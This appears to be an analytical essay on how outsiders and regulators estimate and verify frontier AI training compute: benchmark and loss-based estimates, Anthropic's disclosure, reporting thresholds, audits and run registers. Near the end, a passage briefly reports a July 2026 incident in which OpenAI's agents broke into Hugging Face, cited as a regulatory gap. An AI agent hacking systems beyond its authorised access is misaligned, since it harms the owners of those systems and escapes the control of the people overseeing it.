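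Epoch attributes the drop to better methods for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. It roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and its competitors were catching up, so it used them on a smaller model. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

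Epoch expected the drop to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. But GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while Grok 4 used about 24 times as much. Even with complete disclosure, the trend in the largest runs over that period would have looked very different from the trend in the most capable models.

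Anthropic's rapidly growing compute bill is also a poor guide to the size of any one of its models. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what the company spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Anthropic's allocation figures

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some information on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three measures: compute allocation, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed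 of AI development*). The company also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor such figures.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). These percentages don't show how much went to final training runs. If Anthropic doesn't count final runs as safety work, they could have used anywhere from 0% to 94% of that week's R&D compute. A single week is also a poor sample, because a company may have a large run under way one month and none the next. To estimate the compute of Anthropic's final runs, outsiders would need its total R&D compute over a full year and the share used for those runs.

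## Estimating compute from capability, and a test of the estimates

Chip and spending records put an upper limit on the size of a hidden run, but they rarely show how much compute a particular model used. If the developer has published neither chip-hours nor data size, an analyst may have to estimate compute from the model's performance alone. Such estimates tend to be too high, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a partial check on their estimates, which also suggested that they were too high.

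### From benchmark scores to FLOP

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. When other details are scarce, Epoch AI turns benchmark scores into a compute estimate as follows:

1. Collect models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4, and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute.
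3. Take a model with unknown compute and read off the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score.
4. Repeat the exercise with some of the scores held out, to check that the answer stays reasonable.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's hardware.

The curves are sigmoids, which are S-shaped, because a score can't rise above 100% however much compute a developer adds. Leaving aside lucky guesses, a simple version is:

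score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

Here x is log₁₀ compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Solving for x gives the estimate:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Suppose m is 24.5 and k is 1.5. A score of 60% then implies 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a score of 62% implies 6.7 × 10²⁴, which is 14% more. Near the top of the curve, a score of 95% implies 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a score of 97% implies 6.6 × 10²⁶, which is more than twice as much. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute. Harder benchmarks would help, but only if enough models with known compute can score above the bottom of the curve.

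Analysts can also combine benchmarks into a single capability score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that does this with item response theory, a method that puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. The index can score a model that has taken only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks.

Holding out scores tests whether the benchmarks give consistent results, but it can't test the main assumption that a model with an undisclosed compute figure needed as much compute to reach its scores as the reference models did. This is a missing-at-random assumption, in which benchmark scores are the recorded data supposed to explain which figures are missing.

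### Why the estimates can't be used to study capability

Analysts studying how capability depends on compute have to exclude these estimates. The estimates lie on or near the fitted curve because they were derived from it, so including them makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI warns against including them, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that analysts can filter them out.

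Costa's audit had capability measurements for 26 systems but lacked compute figures for 19 of them. Estimating the missing figures from benchmark scores would have made a comparison of compute with capability circular for those 19 systems. The mistake could be tempting because the comparison would have looked neat.

### How efficiency gains inflate the estimates

The method also goes wrong when training has become more efficient since developers trained the reference models. In that case:

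estimated compute = true compute × efficiency gain since the reference models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an estimate is 2.4 times too high if its reference models are half a year out of date, six times too high at one year, and 36 times too high at two years.

Epoch's "Likely" grade allows for errors of up to a factor of 10, so a single entry could be six times too high without its grade being wrong. But the grades are for uncertainty in both directions, and this sixfold error makes every affected estimate too high, so averaging many of them wouldn't remove it.

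The error in an estimated growth rate depends on whether the reference models are kept up to date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, reference models that are always one year behind make every estimate six times too high but leave the growth rate correct. If the reference models never change, true growth of 4x a year appears as 24x in a trend made up entirely of such estimates. Real trends contain only some of these estimates, but their share may rise as disclosure falls. New open models still provide up-to-date reference points, but Costa's audit showed that closed models now provide almost none.

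Epoch AI recommends fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This should reduce the error, but it takes some judgement. Efficiency means capability relative to compute, so nobody can measure a closed model's efficiency without knowing its training compute, which is what the curves are used to estimate.

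An analyst could instead divide the estimate by an assumed efficiency gain. If the curves give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the reference models are a year old, a threefold gain would lower the estimate to 10²⁶ and a tenfold gain would lower it to 3 × 10²⁵. Reporting that range is better than reporting the original number. The range still depends on the disclosed data, because researchers estimate efficiency gains from models with known compute, and Whitfill's simulations showed how far selection can distort such estimates.

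Better post-training has a similar effect, because it raises benchmark scores without a larger pretraining run. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models were equally good at predicting text, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so this was 52% of their rate. Someone using a curve fitted to older models would take those 6.9 points as evidence of more compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

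The error can also make compute estimates too low. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137 and the earlier reasoning model o1 scores 142.5, according to 机器之心. Estimating compute from these scores would give o1 the higher figure. GPT-4.5 was the larger model, but it lacked o1's reasoning training.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can seldom check their compute estimates for closed models. An exception came in December, when Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many considerably less, and that outside estimates had usually been too high.

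According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that the growth in model capabilities over the past few years had come mainly from better algorithms, so a model's total training compute now reflects its ability much less well than its pretraining loss does. IT之家 reports that McCandlish, also of Anthropic, likewise attributed many recent gains to algorithms. If they are right, methods that infer compute from capability will probably overestimate Claude's training compute.

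The statements are too vague to use for correcting a database. Anthropic gave no figure for any model and didn't say which estimates it had in mind or how far off they were. "Most" could mean slightly more than half, and the count includes the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models, which nobody would expect to be near 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement that some models that advanced the frontier were also below 10²⁶ FLOP is more informative.

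Anthropic hasn't published its counting method either. The total reportedly includes reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how Anthropic counts 8-bit operations. Developers also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Leaving out the larger model's compute would understate how much compute it took to produce the smaller one.

The statements cover only one company, which is probably not typical. Anthropic believes, without having seen its competitors' data, that it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, outsiders who assumed average efficiency would have overestimated Claude's training compute even if their estimates for OpenAI and Google were about right. Anthropic also had a policy reason to make the statements, because low figures support its case for a lower legal threshold.

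### An outside estimate and its revision

Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 series shows what the disclosure can test. The details in backslashN's thread make it possible to reconstruct the original figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens in all:

6 × 650 × 10⁹ × 78 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these assumptions to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

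6 × 450 × 10⁹ × 27 × 10¹² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The revised figure is about a quarter of the original. Nesov only halved the number of chips, to 25,000 H100s, because the new estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 85 days for the smaller run, which is plausible.

The estimate also has to fit Anthropic's prices. A smaller model costs Anthropic less to serve, so at the same price it should earn a higher profit margin. To keep the margin realistic, Nesov now assumes that Anthropic serves the model at a lower chip utilisation, perhaps 40% rather than the 60–70% in the earlier estimate.

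Nesov changed the assumed model size, training data, number format and serving efficiency to fit one new fact, that the total was probably below 10²⁶ FLOP. Other combinations would also fit, so the revised figure is a reasonable guess given that limit, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence for it.

If the Opus models are among those below the line, the original estimate was at least three times too high, and about four times too high if the revision is right. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, reference models seven to ten months out of date would cause an error of that size. But Nesov worked mainly from hardware, prices and scaling rules rather than benchmark curves, so the comparison doesn't measure the error in Epoch's method. It does show that careful outside estimates of closed models can be several times too high.

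Errors this large can change a trend. In the earlier tipping-point example, growth falls from 4x to 3.2x a year if the withheld models were all a quarter of their predicted size. One company's models can't show that this factor applies to every company, but they make that possibility harder to dismiss.

The disclosure is least helpful for the models that matter most for a frontier trend, because Mythos, Fable and, in Nesov's view, probably Opus 5.5 could be above 10²⁶ FLOP. The LessWrong discussion *my picture of the present in ai* includes a chip-based estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP each for Mythos and Spud, an OpenAI base model from early 2026. The estimate assumes that each company devoted 300 megawatts of its 1–2 gigawatts to one run. That is enough to power 200,000 H100s, which would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

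Nesov now considers a lower figure for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and has cut the forecast for Anthropic's next large run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both revisions apply what Nesov learned from the smaller Claude models to the larger ones. Anthropic has said nothing specific enough to confirm or rule out the new figures.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published pretraining losses, which reflect the training process more directly than benchmark scores do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the company's losses on November 22, 2026 and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Anthropic published its own losses on December 4.

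To measure loss, a developer gives a base model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

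The next table lists some of the published losses alongside Anthropic's capability scores, as 机器之心 reports them. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights. The capability scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

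| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
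| | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Reinforcement learning affects benchmark scores but not loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, for example, have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. Estimating compute from loss therefore avoids one problem with benchmark scores, but it leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is part of the total.

Even for pretraining alone, converting loss into compute takes information that the companies haven't published. If a developer scales up one training method without changing it, loss tends to follow a power law:

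loss = E + A ÷ Cᵅ

C is compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α describe the method and the data. Developers find these constants by training series of small models. Between GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91 according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15. The increase in compute needed for that drop depends heavily on the constants:

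| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E = 0 | 36x | 6x |
| E = 0.5 | about 8,000x | about 90x |

These values are only illustrations, but an outsider has no good way to choose among them. The multiples also measure effective compute, meaning the compute that GPT-4's methods would have needed. If OpenAI used better methods, the actual amount was smaller. Nesov thinks methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. If so, two models from the same developer and year could have the same loss even though one took three times as much compute as the other.

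Developers can also change the loss without a corresponding change in compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that adjusting how fast a model learns at the end of pretraining, or adding other training objectives, can make its loss look worse without harming the finished product. Nesov suspects from the published curves that both companies continue pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. The points would then be stages of a few long runs, and adding up their compute as if they were separate runs would count some of it more than once.

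### The faster decline in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, which could suggest much larger runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding one unreleased model. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for this speedup as roughly four to ten times.

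More compute alone probably doesn't explain the sevenfold speed-up if OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at the usual rate. Under the power law with fixed constants, loss falls at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute, and this rate drops as loss approaches E. A sevenfold speed-up therefore requires that logarithm to be at least seven times as large. If effective compute had been growing 5x a year, it would have had to grow about 90,000x a year in 2026. If it had been growing only 1.5x a year, 18x would have been enough, which OpenAI could have reached with, say, 4x the compute and methods 4.5 times as efficient.

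Good evidence supports a slow start. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered this history. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then solved the problem with Spud, around March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while a backlog of chips allowed several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in similar terms. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra also leave enough time for a large run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months.

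If gw is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to OpenAI's long-run progress, because the first covers the delay and the second covers the catching up. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year between GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99 in late 2022, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That is 2.6 times the earlier slope and about a third of the later one. A delay followed by catching up would also mean that OpenAI's pretraining compute jumped in 2026, but the loss data can't separate the effect of the extra compute from that of research saved up during the delay.

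Part of the acceleration could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came too early to explain a break in February 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code. Ivanov found that open models' perplexities on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, which weakens this objection, at least for open models.

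General capability scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on December 5 to explain the difference. They suggest that it arises because loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write many tokens before answering, and models differ in how well they use those tokens. If they are right, an analyst could infer a sharp rise in compute from OpenAI's loss curve and a steady one from its benchmark scores, for the same models.

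Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was smaller. It fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then by 0.043 a year up to the unreleased November model. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one exaggerates the second rate, because the November model's date doesn't include the usual wait before release.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the faster progress at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the published scores, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that a jump in compute seems the natural explanation. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been in line with Anthropic's earlier growth in compute, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. An outsider looking only at capability would then infer a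 sudden increase in compute at Mythos, even though the models that departed from the trend were the small ones released after it.

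## What this means for monitoring that relies on self-reporting

Outside estimates of a closed model's training compute can be several times too high. An alternative is to ask the developers, as some governments already do. But the answers mostly stay confidential, and regulators have few ways to check them or to notice a developer that never reports.

### What developers have to report

| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Who sees it |
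| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice that a model meets the threshold, serious incidents | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model | Public |
| | | Critical safety incidents | State government |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety protocols | Public |
| | | Safety incidents | State government |
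| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded in 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Planned and ongoing training, security measures, safety test results | Federal government |

The EU AI Act comes closest to collecting the data that a compute trend needs. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, and the Commission can request this documentation.

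California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, uses compute only to decide which models it covers. A developer must publish its safety framework and a transparency report, but neither has to include a compute figure. New York's law is similar, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a third in Illinois, also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The US federal government no longer requires developers to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order required them to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned runs, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).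 In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

A confidential report to a regulator does not correct public estimates of the compute trend. If a developer told the Commission that its latest model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the model's compute entry in Epoch AI's database would still be blank.

A regulator could publish averages without naming any model, but an average over a few developers can reveal individual figures. If only two developers had reported, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The average would also understate growth in the largest runs, because a legal threshold acts like a fixed inclusion rule. If the largest run grows 5x a year and models above the threshold are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the average reported model grows by a factor of only √5, or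 about 2.2, a year.

### Developers that never report

A regulator receives a report only if a developer decides that the law applies and chooses to comply. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, but it has to know that the model exists. A voluntary framework is weaker because a developer with an unusually large run can decline to take part. The regulator's records would then have the same bias as the public ones.

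Self-reporting can also miss models that a developer keeps in house. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, so an internal model such as Anthropic's from November 2026 can stay out of public view.

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. Much of the system needed for independent checks doesn't exist yet. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that California passed two laws in 2026 to certify independent AI auditors, but the state has until January 1, 2029 to get the full registry running.

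Small runs are harder to find from the outside than large ones. In a post on LessWrong, backslashN raises this problem for Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share their algorithms openly. The plan assumes that governments can monitor every computing cluster big enough to use those algorithms dangerously. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ needs about 2,900. If leading models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors have to find much smaller clusters than the plan assumes.

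Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. On Nesov's figures, a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the better methods of 2026.

### What counts as training compute

Even an honest developer has to choose how to count its compute. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* noted that no standard method existed and recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases the researchers knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought fine-tuning compute was impractical to measure, since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

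That advice is now outdated because later stages of training use more compute than they once did. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, producing this synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget.

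A recital of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, whereas Biden's executive order didn't count it. Rules typically also ignore the compute used for the larger "teacher" model in distillation.

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, a fifth as much on reinforcement learning and a quarter as much on synthetic data. It also uses a teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

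| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Plus the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The same model can therefore fall on either side of SB 53's threshold, and the highest total is almost six times the lowest. These differences would also affect compute trends if developers began to publish their regulatory figures. Epoch's estimates leave out synthetic data, so in this example an EU-style figure would be 21% higher for the same model, and a trend that switched from Epoch's estimates to EU-style figures would show some growth that never happened.

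Reported compute totals also depend on the number format. SB 53's threshold is a count of integer or floating-point operations, and an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. According to Nesov, Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. A run that reaches 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit would therefore reach 2.2 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit on the same chips in the same time. A developer near a threshold has a reason to report its total in "16-bit equivalents" unless the regulator forbids it.

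Developers can solve these problems with fairly little effort by separately reporting the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, with the number format for each. Readers can then apply whichever rule they like.

### Runs that stop just below the threshold

A developer can also avoid a legal duty by using slightly less training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute thresholds are fairly hard to get around, because cutting compute generally makes a model less capable. This is a good argument when the cut is large, but it is weak when a small cut is enough. Reducing a run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, brings it under a 10²⁶ threshold with about 6% less compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer makes up that loss in about 12 days.

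Over longer periods, efficiency gains move capable models below a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. At the same sixfold rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year.

A regulator that looked only at reported runs would miss those just below the threshold, because developers don't have to report them. It could also require developers to report runs above a tenth of the threshold, without imposing other duties. The regulator could then see a cluster of runs at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would still have to find out whether the developers had stopped early or miscounted.

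### Whether to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish used the company's disclosure about Claude's training compute to argue for a lower threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some highly capable models. Capabilities may also improve faster without larger runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider the size of a run, what the model can do, and how much AI is speeding up research.

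McCandlish's example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the incident outside the rules. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, but relates this to the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill, SB 1047. A lower compute threshold might not have brought the break-in under SB 53 if the narrower law also left out that kind of incident.

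David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is the best-known opponent of the lower figure. In October, he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

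The hundredfold gap is doubtful. Grok 4, the largest known run, is about 50 times the proposed threshold, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier are less than 10 times the threshold. Sacks's claim about the number of models is better supported. Kumar and Manning project roughly two to three times as many models above 10²⁵ FLOP as above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028.

The cost of reaching the threshold also supports Sacks's argument. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If computing performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in three years, which many startups could afford.

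A compute threshold can be combined with other criteria. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as a threshold for large developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. The threshold for reporting a compute figure could therefore be much lower than the threshold for expensive safety work. Filing one number is a small burden, and records starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would cover far more of the trend than records starting at 10²⁶.

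### What random audits add

With random audits, a regulator can estimate how much compute developers have left out without guessing at their motives. The regulator needs a list of large computing jobs, which could come from cloud providers or from developers' own logs, and picks jobs from it by lottery:

estimated unreported compute = sum of (unreported compute found in a job ÷ that job's chance of audit)

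This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the regulator sets the probabilities instead of estimating them. The estimate is right on average whether developers hide their largest runs, their most efficient ones or a random selection.

Suppose each job on a list of several hundred has an independent 10% chance of being audited, and auditors find three unreported training runs that used 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Dividing by 10% gives an estimate of 30 unreported runs and 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate is very imprecise, because finding three runs is consistent with a true number from 7 to 84. But that range depends only on the random selection of audits, so a regulator could publish it without revealing anything about a particular developer.

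Audits also deter concealment. If a developer hides n runs and each has a chance p of audit, the chance that auditors examine at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a developer hides five training runs and each has a 10% chance of being audited, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the developer hid five new runs every year, the chance would rise to 79% over three years. Raising it to 90% in a single year would require an audit rate of 37%.

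Auditors can only sample runs that are on the list. If two of the five concealed runs took place on a cluster that the regulator doesn't know about, the chance of catching at least one falls from 41% to 27%, and if all five did, it is zero. Auditors may also fail to recognise a disguised training run. If they identify one only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of five listed runs is 30%.

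Giving every job the same chance of audit wastes effort on small ones. A regulator that wants to measure total compute should give larger jobs a higher chance, as long as it records each job's chance. It could also audit every job above a certain size and choose randomly among the rest.

### Public figures and a register of runs

The simplest remedy is to require developers to publish the training compute of each model. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina want such a requirement because without the figures nobody can tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow progress that comes mostly from compute, but they matter less if it comes mostly from methods, and governments may then have less time to react.

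Developers already have their training compute figures, so publishing them would take little staff time. It would fill in missing values for known models, the data most needed for estimating current trends. But it wouldn't reveal unreleased models or failed runs, and outsiders would have to trust the developers' arithmetic.

Requiring developers to register runs before training would cover those missing runs. They would register the planned compute, number format and location of any run above a certain size, then add the actual total when they finish or abandon the run. Clinical trial registries work in a similar way, and Biden's order already required notice of planned runs.

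Such a register would help even if the compute figures stayed sealed for a year. Analysts would know how many runs were missing from the public data and when they took place, and auditors would have a list to sample from. A developer that never filed would still not appear in the register, so a regulator would have to compare the register with records from cloud providers and chip sellers.

The register would burden developers more than publishing compute figures would. Rivals could learn when a developer had started a large run and guess when its next model was due. Training plans also change often, so developers would have to keep correcting their entries. A regulator would need to decide when a failed run that restarts with new settings counts as a new run.

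### Audited workload logs

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more thorough system for checking whether companies are slowing their work on more capable AI. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and person responsible. It would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the result.

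Each publication would also describe some of the projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest describing 30, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a disguised training run took 5% of the compute in that group, the sample would have about a 79% chance of including it. If it took 0.5%, the chance would be 14%.

An auditor could use the logs behind the published shares to add up all the chip-hours for one model and calculate its training compute from a measured utilisation rate. Outsiders have to assume that rate, and they couldn't work out the size of any run from the published shares alone.

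Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is strong enough to stop a company that wants to cheat, but they think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, and OpenAI had the chips that Epoch estimated for the end of 2025, the error over 100 days would be about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 36 times the EU's threshold and most of the compute used to train Grok 4. Audited logs would therefore be much better for measuring the runs a company discloses than for ruling out a hidden one.

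The system would also be expensive and intrusive. Auditors would need access to code, datasets and some customer records. Companies could still evade it by renting chips elsewhere or mislabeling research. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the results where false statements carry legal penalties. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

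### Outside evaluators

A company can instead let independent researchers see its data and report what they find. METR's assessment of Anthropic is one example. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. It also reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

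METR saw the kind of data that public trends lack. Its assessment, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each, along with benchmark scores for internal models and staff interviews. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

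Readers can't check most of the reasoning because METR had to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the public version relies heavily on capability scores, and he reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger. A reader who judged the case on the published evidence alone would be relying on a sample Anthropic selected.

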